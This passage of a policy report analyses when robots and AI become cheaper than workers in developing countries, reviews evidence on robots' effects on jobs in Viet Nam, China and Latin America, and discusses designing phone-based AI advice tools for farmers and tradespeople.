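A machine's yearly cost is its upkeep plus the payments on its purchase price. If the machine costs P, lasts n years and is financed at interest rate r over that time, each yearly payment is P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

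An illustrative machine costs $40,000, lasts five years, and is bought with a loan at 12 percent interest. The payments are about $11,100 a year, and upkeep adds $4,000, for a total of $15,100. The machine runs 4,000 hours a year, roughly two shifts a day, at 60 percent of a person's speed, so it does 2,400 worker-hours of work. Its break-even wage is about $6.30 an hour.

Where workers cost $25 an hour, those 2,400 hours cost $60,000, and the machine saves its owner nearly $45,000 a year. At $1.50 an hour, the same work costs $3,600. That is less than the machine's upkeep, so the employer would lose money on it even if it were free.

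The next table varies the price and speed and keeps everything else the same.

| Price of the machine | 30% of human speed | 60% of human speed | 100% of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $61,000 | $17.40 | $8.70 | $5.20 |
| $40,000 | $12.60 | $6.30 | $3.80 |
| $16,500 | $7.10 | $3.60 | $2.10 |
| Free (upkeep only) | $3.30 | $1.70 | $1.00 |

The highest and lowest purchase prices come from *The hidden cost of India's AI boom*, a newspaper column by Datta (2026). It cites an estimate that India could make humanoids for $16,500 each, 73 percent less than American alternatives, which implies that the American ones cost about $61,000. The column doesn't name the study behind the estimate, and the $16,500 is a manufacturing cost, so it excludes the seller's margin and the work of fitting the robot into a factory. But some robots already sell for about that price. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree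 launched its G1 humanoid, the model that Artificial Analysis simulated, at $16,000 in 2024 for a basic version without dexterous hands.

In late 2023, Bangladesh set a minimum wage for garment workers of 12,500 taka a month, then about $113. Over a 48-hour week, that is roughly 54 cents an hour, well below every figure in the table. The wages of better-paid workers in middle-income countries are much closer to those figures. An employer who pays $4 an hour would save money with a $16,500 robot that works at 60 percent of human speed, or with a $40,000 robot that works as fast as a person.

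Hours of use matter as much as price. A workshop that runs the $40,000 machine for one shift has the same yearly cost as one that runs it for two but half the output, so the break-even wage doubles to $12.60. Small businesses also pay more to borrow. At 30 percent interest, the two-shift machine breaks even at $8.50 instead of $6.30. Both effects suggest that robots will reach large formal factories well before small informal workshops.

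Sharing a machine weakens this protection. Ravindran and colleagues report that centres near Chennai pool AI inspection and production tools for small car-parts firms that couldn't afford their own. A rental business could do the same with plastering machines, so that contractors pay only for the days they use one.

Low wages do not protect workers forever either. If the $16,500 robot ran 7,000 hours a year at full human speed with no extra upkeep, its break-even wage would be about $1.20 an hour. No robot in the tests above comes close to that performance, and heavier use would surely raise upkeep. But the break-even wage depends on robot prices and speeds, which are changing quickly, so a ministry should recalculate it every year.

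#### Adding the cost of failures

The basic formula assumes that the machine never fails. Suppose a worker takes three minutes per piece, so the 2,400 worker-hours amount to 48,000 pieces a year. Each time the machine fails, someone spends 15 minutes clearing the jam and redoing the piece. That time has to be subtracted from the hours the machine replaces.

| Success rate | Hours spent on failures | Worker-hours replaced | Break-even wage |
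|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 120 | 2,280 | $6.60 |
| 96% | 480 | 1,920 | $7.90 |
| 90% | 1,200 | 1,200 | $12.60 |
| 80% | 2,400 | 0 | None |

At an 80 percent success rate, the staff spend as long on failures as they would have spent doing all the work by hand, so the machine doesn't save money at any wage. Playground's count of tasks that robots complete at least 80 percent of the time therefore includes many that no factory would hand over yet. The result depends on how much trouble a failure causes. A robot that drops a bracket can often try again, but a bad cut ruins a customer's cloth. If a failed piece needed only the usual three minutes by hand, the 80 percent machine would break even at a wage of $7.90.

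Robots may be able to do a manual task well before they can do it more cheaply than a person. Playground projects that if progress continues at the rate seen since September, the best system would complete 90 percent of the most difficult tasks in a prominent test of physical robots within a year. Each task would take minutes but cost about $12, which is a full day's pay for a worker earning $1.50 an hour.

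#### Counting what the worker uses

A taxi driver also needs a car, so the calculation should include only the extra cost of a driverless one. Baidu put the price of its newest driverless model at about $28,000 in 2024. If an ordinary taxi costs $13,000, the extra $15,000, spread over five years at 12 percent, comes to about $4,200 a year. Assuming remote supervision and sensor repairs add $6,000 a year, the total extra cost is about $10,200 a year. If the car replaces 5,000 hours of driving a year, the break-even wage is about $2 an hour.

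Apart from the Baidu price, these figures are invented, but they suggest that taxi drivers could face competition at lower wages than factory workers do. A driverless car is as fast as the car it replaces and can work day and night. Motorcycle taxi riders are harder to undercut, because a motorcycle costs far less than a car and the driverless service would have to cover the whole difference.

### When cost is not the reason

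A November 2026 paper by Ravindran and colleagues helps test the cost rule. It sorts examples of AI in Indian work by the factor that mattered most in each. The factors include cost, what AI can do, safety, regulation and the quality of the result.

The clearest cost comparison in Ravindran and colleagues' paper is for call centres. Managed voice AI costs 4 to 9 rupees a minute in India, compared with 8 to 20 rupees for a human agent once office space, management and idle time are included. Break-even reasoning therefore predicts that AI will take over routine calls such as password resets, which is what the paper describes. The advantage may not last, because part of today's low price comes from AI companies selling below cost to win customers. The paper cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, by 2030, generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves,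 more than many offshore agents cost.

Companies can end up reversing automation that looked profitable because the quality of the work falls. A company may see the savings on wages within a month but take a year to notice that it is losing customers. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. By May 2025 its chief executive conceded that the push to cut costs had led to "lower quality", and the company was recruiting people again for difficult cases.

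Sewer cleaning fits the cost rule least well. India has banned cleaning sewers and septic tanks by hand since 2013, yet 498 workers died doing this work between January 2019 and June 2026, according to government data in the paper. Since April 2024, Chennai's water board has used robots that reach into manholes with mechanical arms, and it reported cleaning more than 5,000 manholes and storm drains in the first year. These machines typically cost more up front than paying people. If a sewer robot had the same costs as the $40,000 machine, a city that used it to replace workers on $1.50 an hour would spend about $11,500 more each year than it saved. The city might reasonably spend that to keep people out of toxic gas, but a private contractor probably wouldn't unless someone enforced the ban. Nobody disputes that machines should take over sewer work, but robots have spread to only some places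 because cities lack money and trained operators.

The paper's examples can't show how often each reason applies, because they were chosen as illustrations. Nearly all of them come from formal businesses, and the Klarna case is not Indian. Ravindran and colleagues expect AI to affect informal workers mostly indirectly, such as through prices, access to credit and the survival of nearby businesses. For example, a tea seller outside a call centre can lose customers if the call centre closes, even if the tea seller's own work isn't automated.

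The cost rule still works for judging whether a private employer gains by replacing paid hours with a machine. A ministry using it should check the law first, because a ban or a requirement to use a human worker makes the calculation irrelevant. It should then include a realistic cost for failures. For dangerous work, it should also decide what the workers' safety is worth, since the employer's accounts will leave most of that out.

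### The World Bank's scenarios for 2035

The break-even wage applies to one job at a time. For whole economies, the World Bank modelled how many jobs might be exposed to AI by 2035. In its moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of unexposed occupations become exposed each year, and exposure in low- and middle-income countries rises to only 25 percent of employment. In its advanced scenario, breakthroughs in physical AI raise the yearly rate to 10 percent. By 2035, three-quarters of all occupations are exposed, including many manual ones in manufacturing and farming, and exposure in low- and middle-income countries exceeds half of employment.

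The 10 percent applies to the occupations still unexposed, so slightly fewer become exposed each year. After ten years, 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of the initially unexposed occupations remain unexposed. The Bank's total of 75 percent implies that about 28 percent of occupations were exposed at the start, because 35 percent of the other 72 percent leaves about 25 percent unexposed.

The exposed share of employment rises less than the exposed share of occupations because the largest occupations are added late. The Bank ranks occupations by their generative AI scores and apparently adds them in that order, starting with the highest. In the invented district of 100 workers from the previous section, four of the ten occupations, with 13 workers, are already exposed. If 10 percent of the remaining occupations became exposed each year, about two of the other six would still be unexposed after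 ten years. Motorcycle drivers, street vendors, tailors and domestic cleaners would join the exposed group because they have the highest scores of the six. Eight of the ten occupations would then be exposed, but only 43 of the 100 workers, because the other 57 are farmers and building labourers.

This total depends on very small differences in score. Domestic cleaners score 0.14 and subsistence farmers 0.13. If the farmers scored 0.145, they would be exposed instead of the cleaners, and the total would rise from 43 workers to 80. Real countries have several hundred occupations, which reduces this sensitivity somewhat, but subsistence farming employs so many people in the poorest countries that its rank still greatly affects the total.

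The order is also questionable for physical AI, because a robot's abilities follow a different pattern from a chatbot's. In the Artificial Analysis test, for example, household chores were among the hardest tasks and fitting parts on a conveyor was among the easiest. A better ranking for the advanced scenario would use robot test results, even though these cover few occupations so far. The "over half" figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many jobs physical AI could reach, and it is little help in deciding which workers to prepare first.

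The Bank considers moderate progress the most likely scenario. It was already preparing the report in June 2026, before robot results jumped that autumn, so the advanced scenario now deserves more weight than the Bank gave it. However, three months of faster progress on benchmarks is weak evidence for a ten-year forecast.

Averages for low- and middle-income countries also combine very different economies. Garg and colleagues, who judged each task against local conditions, estimate that automation is feasible for 61.6 percent of tasks in China and 3.3 percent in South Sudan. In low-income countries, simple rule-based software accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks and physical machines for only about 5 percent. In high-income countries, physical machines account for roughly a quarter.

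The Bank argues that adoption will matter more than technical progress. In its baseline scenario, adoption in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold in a decade. But the Bank measures adoption by the share of people who use ChatGPT, which can spread to anyone with a phone and an internet connection. Chatbot use is a poor guide to how quickly machines will take over manual work, because a robot has to be bought, installed and repaired, and it has to cost less than hiring local workers.

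Job loss requires much more than exposure to automation. If a bricklaying robot worked well on a test site, a single global score would count bricklaying as exposed everywhere. A mason earning $1.50 an hour would still be cheaper than a robot that broke even at an hourly wage of $6.30, and would keep the work until the robot's cost fell by three-quarters or wages rose to $6.30. Even then, cheaper walls could lead people to build more of them, and masons might do the corners and repairs that the robot couldn't.

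## Checking forecasts against what has happened to jobs and wages

Factories in developing countries have used industrial robots for long enough that economists can measure what happened to workers nearby. Generative AI is newer, and most of the evidence on it comes from online job advertisements. Both kinds of evidence cover formal jobs much better than informal ones, so estimates of the effects on masons, traders and riders are partly guesswork.

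### Factory robots in Southeast Asia

Industrial robots are programmable machines, usually arms, that weld, paint, assemble and move parts. The robots economists have studied were installed by 2022, before the recent advances in AI-controlled robots, but these studies are still the best evidence of what happens to people when machines take over manual tasks.

The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) covers Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. It estimates that between 2018 and 2022 robots helped create jobs for 2 million skilled formal workers (4.3 percent of such workers) and displaced 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers (3.3 percent). Jobs were created because factories with robots became more productive, expanded and hired more people. These figures imply a net gain of 600,000 jobs, but few of the displaced workers could have taken the new skilled jobs.

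The most detailed evidence is from Viet Nam, where the number of robots per factory worker grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022. Arias, César and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy*, used labour force surveys from 2014 to 2020. They couldn't simply compare places with many robots and places with few, because a booming factory both buys robots and hires people. Instead they worked in three steps:

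1. They recorded each district's mix of industries in 2011, when Viet Nam had almost no robots.
2. They multiplied each industry's share of the district's workers by the number of robots per 1,000 workers that the industry later had nationwide. The sum is the district's robot exposure. Unlike the exposure scores for generative AI, it counts machines in use.
3. They predicted this exposure from robot use in the same industries in 56 other countries, and based their estimates on the predicted part. A local boom can't influence how many robots electronics factories buy in Germany.

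If the electronics industry adds 20 robots per 1,000 workers, a district with 6 percent of its workers in electronics gains 1.2 robots per 1,000 workers, and a district with 1 percent gains 0.2. The difference is one robot per 1,000 workers, a little more than the average increase across Viet Nam between 2011 and 2020.

For each such difference, total employment grew by an extra 6.5 to 9.7 percent and formal employees' hourly wages by an extra 3 to 5 percent. Informal employees' wages showed no clear change. Among people with only primary schooling, however, a district with the extra robot ended up with about 15 percent fewer formal wage jobs than an otherwise identical district without it.

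These results are differences between districts, so they can't simply be added up to get national totals. If an electronics firm moved its jobs from the second district to the first, the comparison would show a gain even with no gain for the country. Arias and colleagues still give a rough national estimate for 2018 to 2022. They estimate that robots created about 255,000 formal jobs for college-educated workers (range 39,000 to 471,000) and displaced 66,800 low-skilled formal workers (range 15,000 to 119,000). The paper isn't independent confirmation of *Future Jobs*, because it comes from the same World Bank research effort and three of its four authors work at the Bank.

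The gains may also shrink as factories add more robots. The employment gain in Viet Nam was larger when the researchers left out the 1 percent of districts with the most robots, which suggests that heavy automation displaces more people. According to the World Bank, manufacturing's share of employment worldwide tends to rise early in robot adoption and then fall, although developing countries in East Asia have not seen that fall so far.

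None of this shows how robots would affect garment workers, because textiles, which employed 8.8 percent of Vietnamese workers in 2020, used very few robots. Computers and electronics used many but employed 1.8 percent of workers.

### Where displaced factory workers went

In Viet Nam, workers displaced by robots probably went into informal work or left the district. Robots had no clear effect on unemployment, but in districts with more robots, informality rose among less-educated workers in routine manual jobs, and more people with little schooling moved away. Arias and colleagues call the evidence on informality suggestive. They compared districts instead of following individuals, so they can't show that any particular worker moved into informal work.

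Viet Nam's national figures did not show this. The country's informality rate fell by 14.5 percentage points between 2011 and 2020 as people left farming for factories and services.

Self-employment and family work also grew, by 5 to 7 percent for each extra robot per 1,000 workers, once the researchers excluded the most robot-heavy districts. Some of these people may have lost factory jobs, while others may have been providing meals or housing for the factories' new staff, since employment also rose in services and construction. The survey didn't collect self-employed people's earnings, so it can't show whether the new work paid well. Men gained most of the formal jobs, while women moved more into informal wage work and self-employment.

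Chinese workers fared worse. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, surveyed the same people between 2010 and 2016 and predicted each city's robot exposure from robot use in nine European countries. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, a person's chance of having a job fell by about 7 percent and hourly earnings fell by 8 percent. Those still employed worked 8 percent more hours. The losses fell mainly on less-educated workers, and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers. Some older workers retired early, while younger ones took more technical training.

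The changes in hours and pay almost cancel out. Someone who worked 50 hours a week at $2 an hour earned $100. After the change, the same person worked 54 hours at $1.84 an hour and earned about $99. So the study found no significant effect on annual earnings, even though people worked longer hours.

The results from Viet Nam and China may conflict less than they appear to. Skilled migrants moved into Viet Nam's robot-heavy districts, so the number of jobs rose while the share of residents with a job stayed the same. A study of districts counts the newcomers' jobs as a gain, whereas the Chinese study tracked individuals, so newcomers couldn't mask what happened to people who were already there. Viet Nam's robot-using industries also export much of what they make, so they can expand more easily when their costs fall. No study has tested how much each of these differences contributes to the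 gap between the two countries' results.

For Indonesia, evidence on firms is easier to find than evidence on workers. Arias and colleagues cite research showing that the manufacturers that use robots there tend to be large, productive exporters. A furniture maker with six employees is therefore more likely to compete with a firm that uses robots than to buy a robot itself.

### How robots abroad affect export jobs

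Robots in rich countries can eliminate jobs in countries that have hardly any robots. Companies in rich countries moved work to Mexico or Colombia partly because wages there were low. If a robot can make the same part cheaply at home, the company may bring the work back, which economists call reshoring. But robots can also make the company's final product cheaper, so the company sells more and orders more imported parts.

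Suppose an American firm makes 100,000 car seats a year and buys ten parts for each from Mexico, a million parts in all. Robots then let it make two of the ten parts at home. If sales stay the same, its orders from Mexico fall to 800,000 parts. If cheaper seats raise sales to 130,000, orders rise to 1.04 million. Sales would have to rise 25 percent, to 125,000 seats, to keep orders at a million parts.

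The effect on work in Mexico depends heavily on which tasks the robots take over. If they do welding that Americans were already doing, the firm still buys ten parts for every seat, so any growth in sales means more work in Mexico.

The evidence on Mexico is divided. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) studied local labour markets there from 1990 to 2015, measuring the share of each area's employment in export industries that were adopting robots abroad. He found that American robots reduced formal employment and slowed export growth. Ripani's *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, written for the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that employment rose in Mexico, which is closely tied to American supply chains, while jobs and wages suffered in Colombia and Brazil. The car seat example shows how either result could occur, so a trade ministry should look at its own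 main export industries before assuming that robots abroad will reduce employment.

Colombia is a cleaner test because it had very few robots of its own and sent 35 percent of its exports to the United States. In *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025) followed 2.9 million formal workers from 2009 to 2016. They found that workers in industries near the top of the range of exposure to American robots had 1.4 percent lower cumulative earnings than workers in industries near the bottom. This loss is small. The scale of their estimates suggests that they measured it against one year's pay, which would make it about five days' pay. Measured against all seven years, it would be about five weeks' pay.

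Workers who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss in earnings, while those who changed industry or moved to another area lost the most. The workers didn't spend measurably fewer years in formal jobs. An earlier paper on Colombia, *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, reported lower employment as well as lower earnings, so the newer finding weakens the case for job losses there. Both papers use social security records, which leave out informal workers, such as people who sew or pack for an exporter's subcontractor without a contract.

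The link to trade is also uncertain. Kugler and colleagues estimate that each extra robot per 1,000 American workers in an industry lowers Colombian exports by about 1 percent with one method and 11 percent with another. Most of the fall was in primary products such as crops and minerals, which depend on harvests and world prices. A fall in these exports doesn't fit the usual account of factories moving back to the United States.

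### Generative AI and job advertisements

The broadest evidence on generative AI comes from a paper by Huang, Liu, Wang and Yu, which informed the World Bank's 2026 report. According to a summary in *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), by the Singapore-based economic research office AMRO, Huang and colleagues used 555 million online job postings from 84 countries between early 2021 and mid-2025. They split occupations into the half that AI could more easily replace and the rest, then compared how postings in each group changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

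In high-income countries, postings in the more replaceable half fell by 5.8 percent relative to the other half, and the gap widened over time. Postings in the more replaceable half could still have grown. If those in the less replaceable half had grown by 10 percent, for example, those in the more replaceable half would have grown by nearly 4 percent.

In low- and middle-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. This doesn't show that AI had no effect, and the World Bank notes that the data don't fully represent these countries. Losses were larger in richer countries and, among countries with similar incomes, in those that exported more digital services and whose people used generative AI more, had more schooling and spoke better English. This pattern suggests that English-speaking countries that sell office work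 abroad are most at risk.

In South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar jobs that are most exposed to AI and easiest to replace. The effect on overall hiring was much smaller. The World Bank also analysed 196,202 firms in the region and found that a rise in exposure from the lower to the upper quartile was associated with a 1.6 percent drop in postings after ChatGPT's release. Local branches of multinationals and firms with foreign customers cut postings more than purely local firms did. In China, a separate study of postings from 2018 to 2024 found the greatest effect on entry-level, high-paying and high-education jobs in larger and richer cities.

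A fall in job postings reduces employment gradually. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 staff and advertises 300 jobs a year to replace the 300 who leave. If it advertises only 240 one year and fills them all, it will end the year with 940 staff, so a 20 percent fall in postings will have reduced employment by 6 percent without any dismissals. If it keeps hiring 240 people a year and 30 percent of its staff keep leaving, it will eventually shrink to 800. The first people affected are applicants, often recent graduates, who don't get hired.

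Online job postings include very little informal work. Contractors find masons by phone or at the corners where day labourers wait, households find cleaners through neighbours, and street traders work for themselves. None of this work is advertised, so even if AI halved it, the number of postings would hardly change. In low-income countries, where about nine in ten workers are informal, a flat trend in postings is evidence about a small group of mostly urban, educated workers.

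The World Bank also reports that the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in developing countries between 2012 and 2023. This offers little reassurance, because nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT. Even the job-posting data end in mid-2025, before the AI agents of 2026 made it practical to automate longer office tasks. The results show how employers responded to early chatbots, and today's systems could have larger effects.

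### Indirect effects on manual and informal workers

AI can affect manual workers indirectly by crowding their trades, as when displaced clerks open market stalls. In the invented district of 100 workers, if one clerk joined six stallholders and the number of customers stayed fixed, average sales per stall would fall by a seventh. The effect would be smaller in a trade such as bricklaying, which a former clerk can't learn in a week.

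The idea that office workers displaced by AI will crowd into informal trades is still a prediction, though what seems to have happened to factory workers in Viet Nam supports it. Young people could also go straight into these trades, which are already crowded, when offices stop hiring. In East Asia and the Pacific, recent job growth has been largely in low-productivity and often informal work, and young people struggle to find jobs, according to the World Bank (2025).

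Displaced office workers also have less to spend. If 500 call centre workers each spent $60 a month on street food, motorcycle taxis and cleaning, losing their jobs could take $30,000 a month from the people they paid, equal to the income of 100 informal workers earning $300 a month each. The evidence from Viet Nam suggests that job changes in one sector do affect workers in others, but there the effect was positive, as growing factories supported jobs in services and construction.

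Spending may also take a while to fall. *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the Chinese research, found no drop in consumption despite the lower wages and employment, because households borrowed 10 percent more. Street sellers might notice little until the borrowing stopped. Generative AI could reduce middle-class spending, but it could also make tutoring or medical advice cheaper and leave families with more money for other things. Both effects have been argued but not measured. The World Bank considers the second likely but says its full extent is still unmeasured.

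When city workers lose jobs to AI, rural incomes could also fall because those workers send less money home. A clerk in Nairobi who sends her parents $50 a month may be paying for a farm labourer or a new roof. If she loses her job to AI, the labourer or the roofer may lose work too, even if nobody in the village has used AI. Her parents might also send her money for a while. So far this is only an argument, but researchers could test it with household surveys and mobile money records.

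Investment in AI could create manual jobs, and this investment is well measured. Chips, electronics and other goods used to build AI systems rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025, according to the World Bank. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. Data centres received more than a fifth of the world's investment in new foreign-owned projects in 2025, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients.

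The number of jobs is much less certain. A data centre needs many builders for a year or two and few staff afterwards, and the World Bank describes its potential to create jobs as a matter of debate. Electronics factories employ more people for longer, but they are also among the heaviest users of robots. If Viet Nam is a guide, many of their new jobs will go to workers with more education. Data centres also use a lot of electricity, and their demand grew by 17 percent in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that the Bank cites. Where that raises local electricity prices, welders and tailors who use electric machines will pay more for power.

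### Indicators a ministry could track

National averages will not show most of these effects. If 3 percent of workers lose a quarter of their earnings, average earnings fall by only 0.75 percent, which inflation and survey error can easily hide. A ministry therefore needs figures for particular occupations and districts, such as street traders in a city with many call centres.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it would miss |
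|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours, split into working and waiting for customers | People working longer to make up for lower pay, or sitting idle | Whether longer hours come from more customers or lower rates |
| Hourly earnings after business costs, including those of the self-employed | Crowding and lower spending by customers | The cause of a fall, and income that people forget or hide |
| Entry into self-employment, with each person's previous job or studies | Office and factory workers moving into informal trades, and graduates starting there | Losses among people who were already in the trade |
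| Formal jobs in social insurance records | Job losses by industry, within months | Where people went next, and all informal work |
| Online job postings | An early slowdown in office hiring | Dismissals, and nearly all hiring of manual workers |
| Money received from relatives | Job losses in cities reaching rural families | Cash carried by hand, unless a survey asks about it |

The indicators are more useful together. If self-employment rises while hourly earnings hold steady, new customers are probably drawing people into the trade. If it rises while hourly earnings fall, more workers are probably competing for the same customers. Longer hours with flat weekly earnings would match what happened to Chinese workers, but a ministry that asked only about weekly pay would miss the change.

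Forecasts are also easier to check when surveys interview the same people again and follow those who move. In Viet Nam, less-educated workers left the districts with the most robots, so a survey that returned only to those districts would have missed some of the people who did worst.

Even good indicators can't show that AI caused a change, because a drought or a new tariff can also empty a market. The robot studies dealt with this by comparing places that had different mixes of industries before the robots arrived. A ministry could similarly compare places with many office jobs exposed to AI to places with few, but it would need data on hours and earnings from before AI spread widely. It can't collect that data later, so it should add questions about hours and earnings to its next labour force survey, even if it doesn't yet plan to analyse the answers.

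## Designing AI tools that farmers, traders and tradespeople can use

A farmer who sprays the wrong pesticide and a mechanic who replaces the wrong part both lose money because they lacked a piece of knowledge. An AI tool can supply it only if it works on the worker's phone and in the worker's language, gives sound advice, and is still running after the first grant ends. Its builder has to answer seven questions, roughly in this order:

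1. Which costly mistake should the tool prevent?
2. Should workers reach it by voice call, text message, messaging app or offline app?
3. Should the model be small enough to run on the phone, or large and far away?
4. Which documents may its answers draw on?
5. Which languages and dialects must it handle?
6. Which questions should go to a person?
7. Who will pay for it in its third year?

### Finding the costly mistake

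A tool is worth building when missing knowledge keeps costing workers money. Designers can estimate the avoidable loss by multiplying the number of mistakes in a month by the cost of each and by the share that good advice would prevent. If a motorcycle mechanic buys the wrong part four times a month, loses $6 each time, and could avoid half of these mistakes with a better diagnosis, the right tool would save him up to $12 a month. A bookkeeping chatbot would be easier to build, but if it saved him an hour a week, worth $1.50, he would gain only about $6.50 a month.

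Text messages can meet some needs without a chatbot. Everyone in a village needs the same weather forecast, for example, so a short message is enough. In Benin, texting farmers the next day's forecast brought them gross benefits of $104 to $356 a year each, according to the Innovation Commission's *Digital Agriculture* (2023).

Conversation and photographs are most useful for questions about a specific problem, such as a sick plant or a broken pump. Few workers have an expert to ask about these problems. In Nigeria, a single extension agent (a government farm adviser) may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, according to the World Bank.

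### Matching the channel to the phone

About 3.4 billion people have no access to mobile internet, and the World Bank estimates that 3.1 billion of them live within reach of a mobile broadband signal. The cost of phones and data keeps many of them offline, so building more masts won't help most of them. Developers should find out which phones the intended users own, and who else uses those phones, before choosing how to deliver a tool.

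| Channel | What the worker needs | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | Any phone and a signal | Spoken questions from people who can't read | No photographs, and someone pays for every minute |
| Text message | Any phone, and the ability to read | Forecasts and prices | Very short answers |
| Messaging app | A smartphone and data | Voice notes, photographs and follow-up questions | Data costs, and a chat history that others may read |
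| Offline app | A smartphone and one download | One narrow task, such as checking a leaf | Updates need a connection |

Ask Viamo Anything (AVA) answers questions over an ordinary phone call. Viamo, a social enterprise that runs phone information lines, launched it in Zambia in May 2023. A caller dials a short number, picks AVA from a spoken menu and asks a question. Software turns the speech into text, ChatGPT writes an answer, and other software reads it aloud. The answer arrives in about three seconds. According to *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), a report for the mobile industry association GSMA, around 36,000 people had asked 614,000 questions by January 2025. In Nigeria, where Viamo later launched a similar service, a blind man without a smartphone told Reuters that people could ask questions for as little as 10 naira, less than one US cent.

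Few of the Zambian questions were about work. In a sample of 730, 7 percent concerned farming, compared with 23 percent on health and 21 percent on education. More than three-quarters of the daily users sampled were under 25, and over a third were under 18. A ministry that wants to help farmers can't assume that a popular general phone line will reach them. Many early callers left "empty" questions, and the number of questions rose after Viamo added spoken examples to the greeting. Examples about maize pests or poultry would probably prompt more farming questions.

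### Choosing where the model runs

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools that can work where power and connectivity are scarce. Some contain a small language model, with relatively few parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Others contain a narrow model for a single task, such as spotting a crop disease. The Bank also includes large models in distant data centres if people can reach them from a basic phone. It gives these rough sizes:

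| Parameters | Memory needed | Where the model can run | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or fewer | 2 to 20 GB | On a phone or laptop | No connection |
| 10 to 100 billion | 20 to 200 GB | On one server | Local network only |
| Over 100 billion | Over 200 GB | In a data centre | Internet at all times |

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 GB of memory. Many cheap smartphones have 4 GB or less, and their other software uses part of that. A model that "runs on a phone" may therefore need a phone that a street trader can't afford. InkubaLM, which the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2026) presents as an example of small AI, has 0.4 billion parameters and would need about 0.8 GB. It handles Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa.

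Small models are also improving. According to the Bank, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. At two bytes per parameter, storing such a model took over 1,000 GB in 2022 and less than 8 GB in 2024.

Nuru is small in the strict sense because it uses a narrow model that runs on a phone without a connection. A farmer points the camera at a cassava leaf, and the model identifies the disease. The Bank notes that Nuru has proved more accurate than extension agents. In the 2020 study behind that finding, Latifa Mrisho and colleagues put Nuru's accuracy at 65 percent, compared with 40 to 58 percent for extension agents and 18 to 31 percent for farmers. About a third of Nuru's diagnoses were still wrong, but checking six leaves on each plant raised its accuracy to between 74 and 88 percent, so a simple instruction to photograph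 more leaves can prevent many of the errors.

Nuru can't advise a farmer on where to buy healthy cuttings, and AVA can't examine a leaf. Their costs differ too. The Bank lists low running costs and low energy use among the advantages of small AI, but AVA relies on ChatGPT, so it has neither advantage over other ChatGPT-based services. A buyer should therefore assess each tool individually rather than rely on the "small AI" label.

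Developers can choose a model's size separately from the channel people use to reach it. *KrishokBondhu* (2025) describes a phone advice line for Bengali-speaking farmers that uses a language model with only about 4 billion parameters. Using a small model saves the operator money, and running it on a server means farmers don't need to buy better phones.

### A farm question from start to finish

Farmer.Chat, now usually written FarmerChat, is an advice service from the non-profit Digital Green. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe how an early version worked. Suppose a potato grower in Kenya sends a voice note in Swahili asking why her leaves have dark spots:

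1. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a translation service puts it into English. The team got better answers this way than by having the model work directly in the farmer's language.
2. A language model identifies what she wants, rewrites the question using her earlier messages, and splits it into smaller ones, such as which diseases cause dark spots and how to treat them.
3. The software searches a library of vetted material, including training manuals, crop guides, video transcripts and lists of banned chemicals. It stores each short passage as a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can find a passage about "lesions" when the farmer asked about "spots".
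4. A stronger model, GPT-4 in this version, discards irrelevant passages and ranks the others.
5. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a reply from the best passages.
6. The service translates the reply into Swahili and reads it aloud.

Steps 3 to 5 are a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents it has just looked up instead of relying only on its training. Experts vet the library beforehand, and reviewers study logs and farmers' ratings afterwards, but no expert reads the reply before the farmer hears it.

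An answer took nine seconds on average, including three to rank the passages. Farmers in the studies used a messaging app and didn't complain about the wait, but nine seconds of silence on a phone call could make people hang up.

Farmer.Chat answered about 75 percent of questions and AVA responded to 95 percent, but these rates don't measure the quality of the advice. Farmer.Chat declined questions that its library couldn't support, whereas the Zambian pilot let ChatGPT answer almost anything outside a list of sensitive topics. Deshpande notes that Viamo doesn't fully control the quality of AVA's answers. Viamo has since adopted tools that can restrict answers to material from expert partners.

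An early version of FarmerChat used only curated material and failed to answer many farmers' questions, according to Sharma's *How an AI-Based App Is Bridging the Information Gap for India’s Farmers*, written for the Rockefeller Foundation, which supports the app. Digital Green now adds research databases and specially trained models. Using only curated material still seems right for pesticide doses, where a wrong answer can poison someone, but a broader library is probably worth the extra risk when a farmer is choosing a potato variety.

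### Generic and dangerous advice

A good tool for advising farmers on fertiliser would ask for the size of the plot and give the answer in bags. "Apply fertiliser appropriately" is unlikely to be wrong, but it is too vague to act on. A specific recommendation would be 120 kg of urea per hectare, half of it 21 days after transplanting rice and half at 45 days, but the farmer would still have to work out the amount for their own plot. On 0.2 hectares, each dose is 12 kg, or about a quarter of a 50 kg bag.

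An AI tool would also have to ask farmers how big their bags are. A "bag of rice" might hold 10 kg for one farmer and 5 kg for another who sells to a different buyer, according to O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming*. If the tool uses the wrong size, its harvest estimate will be double or half the real amount.

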